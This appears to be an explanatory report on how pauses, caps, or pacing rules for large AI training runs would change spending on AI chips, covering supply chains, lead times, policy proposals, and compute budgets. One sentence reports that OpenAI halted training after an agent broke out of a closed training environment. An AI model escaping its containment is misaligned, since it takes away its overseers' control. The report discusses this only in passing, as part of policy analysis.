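# How a Pause or Cap on Large AI Training Runs Would Change Investment in AI Chips

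## Training runs, the chips they use and the firms that pay for them

AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, chips that do the models' arithmetic quickly and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Proposals to pause, cap or pace the training of the largest models would restrict one use of these chips and leave the others lawful. Chip sales would therefore not fall by the full cost of the restricted training. Companies would spend some of that money on the same chips for other work and some on different chips, delay some of the spending, and cancel the rest.

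A hypothetical laboratory has ordered 100,000 accelerators, through a cloud company, for its next large training run. A third of the chips are already installed in a finished data hall, a third are still on order from the chip designer, and the rest will go into a building still under construction. The government then announces a one-year pause on training runs above a set size. The laboratory can use the installed chips to serve customers, but it has to decide whether it still wants the chips on order, and the cloud company has to decide whether to finish the building. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of one real site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at $32 billion, which shows how much money such decisions can involve.

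### What training and inference ask of the hardware

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The chips all work on one model and constantly exchange results, so pretraining needs fast links between chips as well as fast arithmetic.

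In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a task, software or people score the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards those that scored well. RL therefore needs hardware that can both run the model to produce attempts, much as in ordinary use, and train it.

Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than pretraining, and how fast data moves in and out of memory often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, now rates inference hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (*Our latest work*).

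Bengio and colleagues find that recent AI gains have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used. A limit on training that counted only pretraining would not restrict either.

### Three classes of accelerator

A merchant GPU is a general-purpose accelerator that its designer sells to any buyer. The current example is Nvidia's rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 system. CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius are already receiving it, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Grunewald and Phenicie point out in *How AI Chips Are Made* that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also have features for work unrelated to AI models, such as genomics.

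A custom accelerator is a chip that one large buyer designs or commissions for its own needs. Google's TPU is the best-known example. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner on the chip, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

Inference accelerators mainly run trained models and are poorly suited to training large ones. In June, OpenAI (2026) unveiled one called Jalapeño, which it developed with Broadcom. OpenAI did not design the chip for training and still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

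The classes overlap, since Jalapeño is also a custom accelerator and Nvidia sells its own inference accelerator, the LPU. In April the market-research firm TrendForce (2026) expected demand for several hundred thousand LPUs in 2026, with a target of twice that in 2027. A laboratory that moved its spending from training chips to inference chips might therefore still be paying Nvidia.

### One dollar, from the laboratory to the toolmaker

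Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. AI laboratories typically spend much of their computing budget renting chips from cloud companies. The cloud company usually buys the chips before it collects rent on them, so it bears part of the loss if the laboratory stops renting.

Cloud companies pay chip designers such as Nvidia. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres. More than half of the data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies), and the rest came from smaller AI clouds and other businesses. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75%, meaning that it spent roughly 25 cents of each dollar of revenue on making its products.

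Those 25 cents go to manufacturers. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces nearly all leading accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI estimates in its chip cost data that four designers spent about $53 billion on accelerator components (processors, memory, packaging and boards) in 2025.

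At the end of the chain, the foundry and the memory makers pay the companies that equip their factories. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 25 projects under construction, according to a report on its October earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

Much of this money is already committed. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, and the new total is about thirteen times the cost of everything it sold in that quarter. Its commitments to suppliers and customers together come to $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Memory alone accounted for $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory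 commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia has also paid to reserve packaging and testing capacity through 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). If Nvidia lost some of its training customers because of a pause, it would still owe its suppliers, so it would have a strong reason to find other buyers, at lower prices if necessary.

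Manufacturers have more room to switch products. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the company's April earnings call (TSMC, 2026) that smartphones and cars use the same generation of production lines as AI chips. Memory makers could turn HBM lines back to ordinary memory. The ratio in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) implies that ordinary memory needs only a quarter to a third as many wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips). Neither switch would fully protect manufacturers' profits, because AI buyers have been paying higher prices while supply is scarce.

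### Lead times

How quickly each firm can react depends on how far ahead it has to order or build.

- Ordering chips takes roughly three to nine months. New orders for Nvidia's B300 wait 26 to 40 weeks and those for the rack-scale GB300 14 to 26 weeks, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*, who relays a Taiwanese newspaper's supply-chain sources.

- Building a large AI data centre takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, a range that GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) takes from Epoch AI's tracking of real sites. The fastest of the gigawatt-scale sites due in 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had a target of 12 months, according to Quartz (2026).

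- Designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes 1.5 to two years, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. OpenAI gives nine months for Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) start the clock at the first hiring for the team, in mid-2024, and get about 16 months. With first deployment due by the end of 2026, the whole project will have taken about two and a half years.

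- Building a chip factory (a fab) takes two to three years, and bringing it up to full output another one to two, according to Wei. In a 2025 analysis of lead times, Epoch AI arrived at four to five years for a new leading-edge fab, and about two years for a major upgrade of an existing one, of which 12 to 18 months is the wait for ASML's equipment.

If a pause lasted six months, a buyer who cancelled a B300 order on the first day and reordered on the last could wait another 40 weeks, receiving the chips about 15 months after cancelling. A buyer who kept the order could use the chips for inference during the pause and have them ready for training when it ended. A short pause therefore gives buyers little reason to postpone orders while the queue lasts, though that could change if the pause itself emptied the queue.

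A fab that TSMC started today would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031, so a one-year pause should affect the decision to build it only by changing TSMC's view of demand around 2030. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC looks beyond its own orders and checks cloud companies' finances, data-centre construction and power supply before it plans capacity. In October, amid calls to slow AI development, TSMC still found that demand exceeded supply.

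### Pause, cap and pacing

In public debate, "pause" can refer to several different rules. A training-compute pause forbids training runs above a set size for a limited time. A training cap limits the computation used in any one run, with no set end date. Pacing limits how fast models' capabilities may grow and need not specify an amount of computation.

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, times the number of seconds. In Epoch AI's illustration, 1,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading GPU of 2022) can each do about 10^15 operations per second and achieve 30% of that. Over two months, or 5.2 million seconds, they perform

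1,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5.2 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the same total in about 15 hours if it ran as efficiently. If a cap were set at exactly that total, the cluster's owner could still train one permitted model after another or rent the chips out for inference. But the cap would remove the main reason for putting 100,000 chips in one place.

Buyers would probably respond differently to a pause, a permanent cap and pacing. Waiting makes sense during a pause with a credible end date, because the original plan becomes legal again, while a permanent cap has no end date to wait for. Under pacing, a laboratory might keep buying chips and train its next model later, or it might find that a smaller run already reaches the limit.

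### Redeployment, substitution, delay and cancellation

A pause or cap can change planned spending on training clusters in four ways. In redeployment, someone buys or keeps the same chips but uses them for work the rule permits. In substitution, the money buys another kind of accelerator or one from another vendor. In delay, the buyer makes the same purchase later, and in cancellation, the buyer never makes it. Redeployed chips could go back to training as soon as a pause ended. Researchers call computing capacity that builds up this way a compute overhang.

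Suppose that buyers had planned to spend 100 units of money this year on one vendor's GPUs for training clusters. After a pause begins, they redeploy 50 units, substitute 10, delay 25 and cancel 15. These numbers are invented. The vendor sells 50 units' worth of GPUs this year instead of 100, and 75 in total once the delayed orders return. The table compares this response with three others, assuming that every substitute comes from a rival vendor and arrives within the year.

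| Response | Redeployed | Substituted | Delayed | Cancelled | Vendor's sales this year | All vendors' sales this year | Vendor's eventual sales | All vendors' eventual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of each | 50 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| Redeploy half, substitute half | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Redeploy half, delay half | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
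| Redeploy half, cancel half | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The vendor's sales this year are 50 in every row, so an investor who saw only that number could not tell whether customers had switched to a rival, delayed their purchases or cancelled them. Industry-wide sales would show whether customers had switched, but investors could not tell delay from cancellation until the pause ended.

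A queue of waiting customers would hide even more of the drop in demand. If other customers were already waiting for 50 units of the same GPU, the vendor could ship to them at once and still report sales of 100. Sales would then fall only when the queue ran out, perhaps several quarters later. New B300 orders wait as long as 40 weeks, so steady sales in the first months of a pause would be weak evidence of its eventual effect.

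Nobody has imposed a pause on large training runs, so the evidence on how one would change chip investment is indirect. The texts of the proposals determine which work would stay legal. Company accounts and outside estimates give some idea of how much chip spending depends on large runs, and chip engineering limits which accelerators could move to other work at a reasonable cost. Economic models can estimate investment from assumptions about demand, but the estimates are only as reliable as the assumptions. Past slowdowns in chip improvement and sudden collapses in demand for semiconductors provide historical evidence. US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, closed off part of the market by law, but they restrict who may buy a chip rather than what the buyer may train on it. Share prices after public calls for a slowdown reflect what investors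 expected, but also any other news from the same day.

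## What the proposals would limit

A rule on AI training has to limit something that a regulator or auditor can measure. Existing proposals, none of which is law, would limit the operations in one training run, the hardware a company may own or build, the share of its chips it may use for research, or the capability of its models. A company that reached a limit on operations per run could still use its chips for other work, but one that reached a limit on hardware would have to stop buying chips.

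### Operations in one training run

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They did not specify a limit in FLOP or ask anyone to stop running models or making chips. No major laboratory stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones.

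Later drafts set numerical limits. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. It would apply to the states that joined it, with the United States and China at its centre, and would have no fixed end date. Companies could continue to run existing models, and factories could continue to make AI chips under monitoring. No government has adopted the draft.

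The lower such a threshold is, the smaller the clusters it affects. If each H100 performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier illustration, 1,000 of them reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow 100,000 H100s to run for the same time. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at 10^26 FLOP would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's models that year, while MIRI's limit, a hundred times lower, would probably have prohibited them.

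A binding limit would reduce the value of the fast links that join the largest clusters more than it would reduce the value of the chips, as in the earlier example of the 100,000-chip cluster.

### Chips and buildings

A hardware cap limits the chips that a company may own or use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the example of a cap at 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would allow a company five Nvidia H100 GPUs or 16 A100s from the previous generation. Governments could enforce such a cap with a central chip registry and a feature on each chip that verifies its location. A registry alone would not reduce purchases. MIRI's draft, for instance, would require owners to register any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it, but would still let them use it for permitted work.

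A low hardware cap would restrict inference as much as training, since a company cannot serve customers with chips it is not allowed to own. It would prevent most of the redeployment of chips from training to inference that a limit on training runs allows. Unless governments exempted inference, companies would cancel planned purchases above the cap.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes national safeguards into law. It would apply to the companies that build data centres rather than to those that train models. Existing sites could continue training and inference. Chip factories could continue production, but their customers would run out of places to install the chips.

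For the hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 accelerators, a construction moratorium would not affect the third already installed. It would affect the third meant for the unfinished building only if the law treated a half-built data centre as a new one. Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not do so before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

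A limit on new sites set in gigawatts would work differently from a full moratorium. Operators could keep replacing old chips with ones that do more computation for the same electricity, so the rule would favour the newest and most efficient chips over cheaper, older ones.

### How FLOP caps and hardware caps affect research

A cap on computation slows AI less if researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Barnett, who works at MIRI, tried to measure how much caps would also slow that research. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 from Meta and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he estimated the total operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

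His FLOP cap limits the total operations that a company or researcher may use in a period, for example 10^21 per month, rather than the operations in one training run. By the same H100 arithmetic, that monthly allowance would keep little more than one H100 busy. If regulators counted inference against it, large chip purchases would be as pointless as under a strict hardware cap.

Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under various caps. A FLOP cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a hardware cap of eight H100s. The two caps would have blocked different sets of innovations. ZeRO, a method for dividing training among many chips, used negligible FLOP but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so only the hardware cap would have blocked it. The transformer, the design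 behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older GPUs. A quarter of the innovations used negligible FLOP.

However, among innovations that used significant computation, the number of operations required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware speed required by a factor of about 2.1. If that growth continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow research, even though developers used 10 to 100 times those amounts to train the leading models of 2025.

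The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. Failed attempts and later full-scale tests would add to the computation, so the caps might have blocked more than half. The caps would have blocked less if researchers had responded by running smaller experiments, or the same ones for longer on fewer chips. Barnett also looked only at pretraining methods in open models, so the result is a poor guide to reinforcement learning or to research inside the leading companies.

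Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow this research dramatically and that governments would also need other legal measures. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. A government worried about capability would therefore have reason to keep lowering the cap, and a cluster that was legal when a company ordered it might be too large for any permitted run a few years later.

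### The share of chips used for research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI development, has proposed a fixed cap on the share of a company's chips used to make models more capable. The cap would cover training, experiments and data generation, along with the use of AI models inside the company to support them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

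Larsen and Dean illustrate the effect with a company that cuts this work from 64% of its computing to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, safety-related work takes most of the rest, and idle capacity stays at 7%. The report would class this as pure redeployment. But the illustration assumes that customers would use about 2.7 times as much computing as before, and the company might have to lower its prices to persuade them. Lower prices would give it less reason to order more chips.

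A cap on the share of a company's chips used for research could also encourage purchases. Under a 20% cap, a company already at the limit that wanted 1,000 more chips for research would need another 4,000 for permitted work. If those 4,000 could pay for themselves, buying all 5,000 would be the lawful way to expand research.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems would improve AI very rapidly. They think this delay is probably too short and would use it to prepare stricter rules.

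In early December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill with a similar cap, SB 27, in the California legislature. The bill has not yet passed. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the cap would take effect on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous 12 months, counting both computing and pay, and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers would also have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate their research, though they could serve it to customers in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

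### Capability and its growth

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers produce AI above a specified level of capability. Shortly before the paper appeared, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing.

In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek wider agreement, including with China. He gave no figure for the rate and wrote that pacing progress did not mean halting training. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models became critically dangerous.

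In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set a "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI, alongside broader measures to pace development. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days and that Amodei has indicated the delay could grow.

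A waiting period should have little effect on chip demand. The company can sell access to its new model immediately and continue its research with the previous one, and both activities use the same chips.

Two laboratories have gone further and interrupted their own training. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Parekh reports. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a closed training environment. Neither case is much evidence of how a longer pause would affect chip orders, since six weeks is less than half the shortest wait for a new GB300 order.

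OpenAI's own proposal concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually appeared, then over N tokens

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A better predictor gives the right tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.7, perplexity is about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

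In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published loss figures for the company's models and argued that developers should commit to common safety limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting major new capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki did not propose that range as a limit. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders repeated the call for common limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that they did not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. The proposal would apply only to developers that chose to join, and it would not limit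 inference or chip production.

Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Auditors would have to guard against manipulation of the figure.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A developer would have needed 11 months to reduce its loss from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would need about seven weeks at the new one. A limit that seemed distant when a company ordered its chips could therefore apply before they arrived.

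Over time, a loss limit would reduce the hardware needed for pretraining. If reaching the limit takes 10^26 FLOP today and the compute required keeps falling threefold each year, reaching it would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 10^25 the year after. The largest run worth doing would therefore keep shrinking. Under a FLOP cap, the largest run would stay the same size and produce a better model each year.

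| Quantity limited | Example | Hardware affected first | Uses left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | MIRI's draft agreement | The largest clusters with fast links between chips | Inference, smaller training runs |
| Hardware owned or used | Barnett's hardware cap | All accelerators above the cap, including inference accelerators | Any use of the chips below the cap |
| New data centres | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Chips ordered for future buildings | Training and inference at existing sites |
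| Share of chips used for research | SB 27 | Clusters for training and experiments | Serving customers |
| Time before a new model may assist research | Amodei's waiting period | Almost none | Serving customers, research with older models |
| Pretraining loss | Pachocki's common limits | The largest pretraining clusters | RL, inference |

### Why a loss limit would favour reinforcement learning

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. He welcomed the exchange of data but objected to basing a limit on loss. His main objection is that developers measure loss after pretraining but before RL, so RL can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

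*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article that show how far loss and capability can diverge. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set at a loss of 0.9 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

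Once a laboratory reached the limit, it could not lawfully gain from more pretraining but could still gain from more RL, so it would have a strong reason to move chips and researchers to RL. Kaplan considers this dangerous because RL may be the riskier way to make models more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use the time to find better training methods.

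The shift would change the kind of computation that laboratories need, because much of RL consists of running the model, as inference does. In an invented example, a laboratory uses 50 of every 100 chip-hours for pretraining, 20 for RL and 30 for serving customers, and spends 70% of its RL time producing attempts. Running models then takes 44 hours: 30 for customers and 14 within RL. If a loss limit cuts pretraining to 10 hours and RL grows to 60, running models takes 72 hours. The laboratory could keep all its chips busy while needing more fast memory and less of the networking that joins a whole data centre into one machine.

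Whether RL could absorb that much computation depends on how far it can improve a model whose pretraining has stopped advancing. OpenAI's record suggests the improvement could be large. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that today's pretrained models are already good enough for RL to produce a superhuman AI researcher, though they are unsure. Pachocki, however, regards better prediction as the main source of surprising new capabilities, and OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. If he is right, returns from RL would diminish under a loss limit,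 and developers would have to use some of the freed chips outside training.

Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would also count gains from RL, so laboratories at the limit would have much less reason to move their chips from pretraining to RL, and chip demand would depend more on inference.

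### The political response

The laboratories' leaders have so far backed measures that leave companies free to buy chips. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) finds a fragile consensus for pacing in Washington and San Francisco but no agreement on what it means in practice. This makes it hard for chip buyers to prepare, because a waiting period and a share cap can both be called pacing.

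Critics disagree about what is wrong with the companies' plans. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short and wants development to stop. Davidmanheim would also start by halting all training until developers had agreed on rules. Such a halt would stop RL as well as pretraining, leaving inference as the main use for laboratories' chips.

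Any federal law will probably have to wait for the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses, as Parekh's next *AI* newsletter (2026) notes. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). SB 27 could then apply alongside a weaker national rule, and the largest developers would have to plan their chip use around California's cap.

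## How much chip spending depends on large training runs

A rule on training reduces chip purchases only if buyers wanted the chips for training. The leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. They use part of that to serve customers and most of the rest for experiments, rather than for the final runs that produce a released model. Final runs may account for only about 2% of spending on AI chips. If a rule also stopped the research that leads up to them, the share of spending affected could reach about a third.

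### Final runs, experiments and customers

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on research computing with the cost of the final runs that trained their released models. Research computing covers everything except serving customers, including experiments, generating training data, training models that never become products, and the final runs. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% in the year to mid or late 2025.

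The Chinese companies published their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of each final run from its size:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × fraction achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 2% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, which was $9.863 billion according to Sacra's profile of the company. The H800, a version of the H100 made for China, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% of that speed, it performs about 9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so the run would take about 112 million chip-hours.

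The percentages are rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu estimate that the model cost between $5 million and $51 million. Z.ai's total excludes hardware the company owns. Large runs that never led to a release count as research rather than final runs, but a pause would forbid them too, so the true share for large runs is probably higher than 10%. The final-run figure also includes RL on released models, which Denain and Wu do not separate from pretraining.

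Evidence on how AI companies split their computing between research and customers covers only a few companies and years. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025 and gave research a higher share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relies on press reports of $4.1 billion in training costs and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. If the other 60% of revenue all paid for inference, inference cost $2.7 billion, but this estimate may be too high because some of that money probably paid for other things.

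Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, gives better figures for 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports. Most of it went to research, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total. (Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing cannot be right, because it is larger than the whole computing bill.)

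| Developer and period | Computing bill | Share for research | Final runs as a share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 60% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | about 70% | no estimate |

OpenAI's research share fell while Anthropic's seems to have risen, even though Anthropic's revenue was growing faster. Anthropic's rise is uncertain because its 2025 and 2026 figures come from different methods, but there is no sign yet that inference will soon crowd out research at every laboratory.

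Final runs may also affect chip orders more than their share of spending suggests. A run that needs 10% of a year's research computing could occupy every research chip for about five weeks. A laboratory might buy a cluster large enough for that run and use it for experiments the rest of the year. If a pause prevented the final run, the laboratory could still lawfully run the experiments, but it might no longer want such a large cluster. The share of the research budget that depends on large runs in this way is unknown, and it greatly affects the overall estimate.

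### The laboratories' share of the world's accelerators

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025, measured as an equivalent number of H100 chips. Its central estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, for a total of 6.1 million.

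The estimate for OpenAI is among the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a second estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The plausible range for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides chips between the laboratory and its other businesses.

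Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents are in operation worldwide, assuming that chips take one quarter to go from sale to use. The five laboratories would then have 38% of that compute. If the delay is two quarters, the total drops to 12 million and their share rises to about half.

Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing, but their laboratories probably use only around half of that. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies that pay to use Gemini. Meta also uses its chips to select the posts and advertisements its users see, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that this work takes about as much computing as frontier AI. A pause on large runs would not affect these uses. Smaller developers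 and companies running freely downloadable models use much of the remaining capacity. Some may train models above a low threshold, so counting only five laboratories could understate the effect of a strict rule.

Spending on new chips depends on how fast each user is growing as well as on who uses the existing chips. Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026 while the world's total triples. For every 100 units of capacity at the end of 2025, the world would add 200 during 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which started with 18 of the 100, would add about 55. The other three laboratories, which started with 20, would add 40 if they grew at the same rate as the world. The five would then take about 47% of new capacity, compared with the 38% they had at the end of 2025.

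### What buyers have promised to spend

*AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI capital expenditure for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a combined figure of $156.1 billion in the first quarter for the large buyers Epoch follows, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, and a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this money pays for data-centre leases and power rather than chips. The totals also don't show how the chips are used, because a cloud company records the same purchase whether its tenant trains models or runs them.

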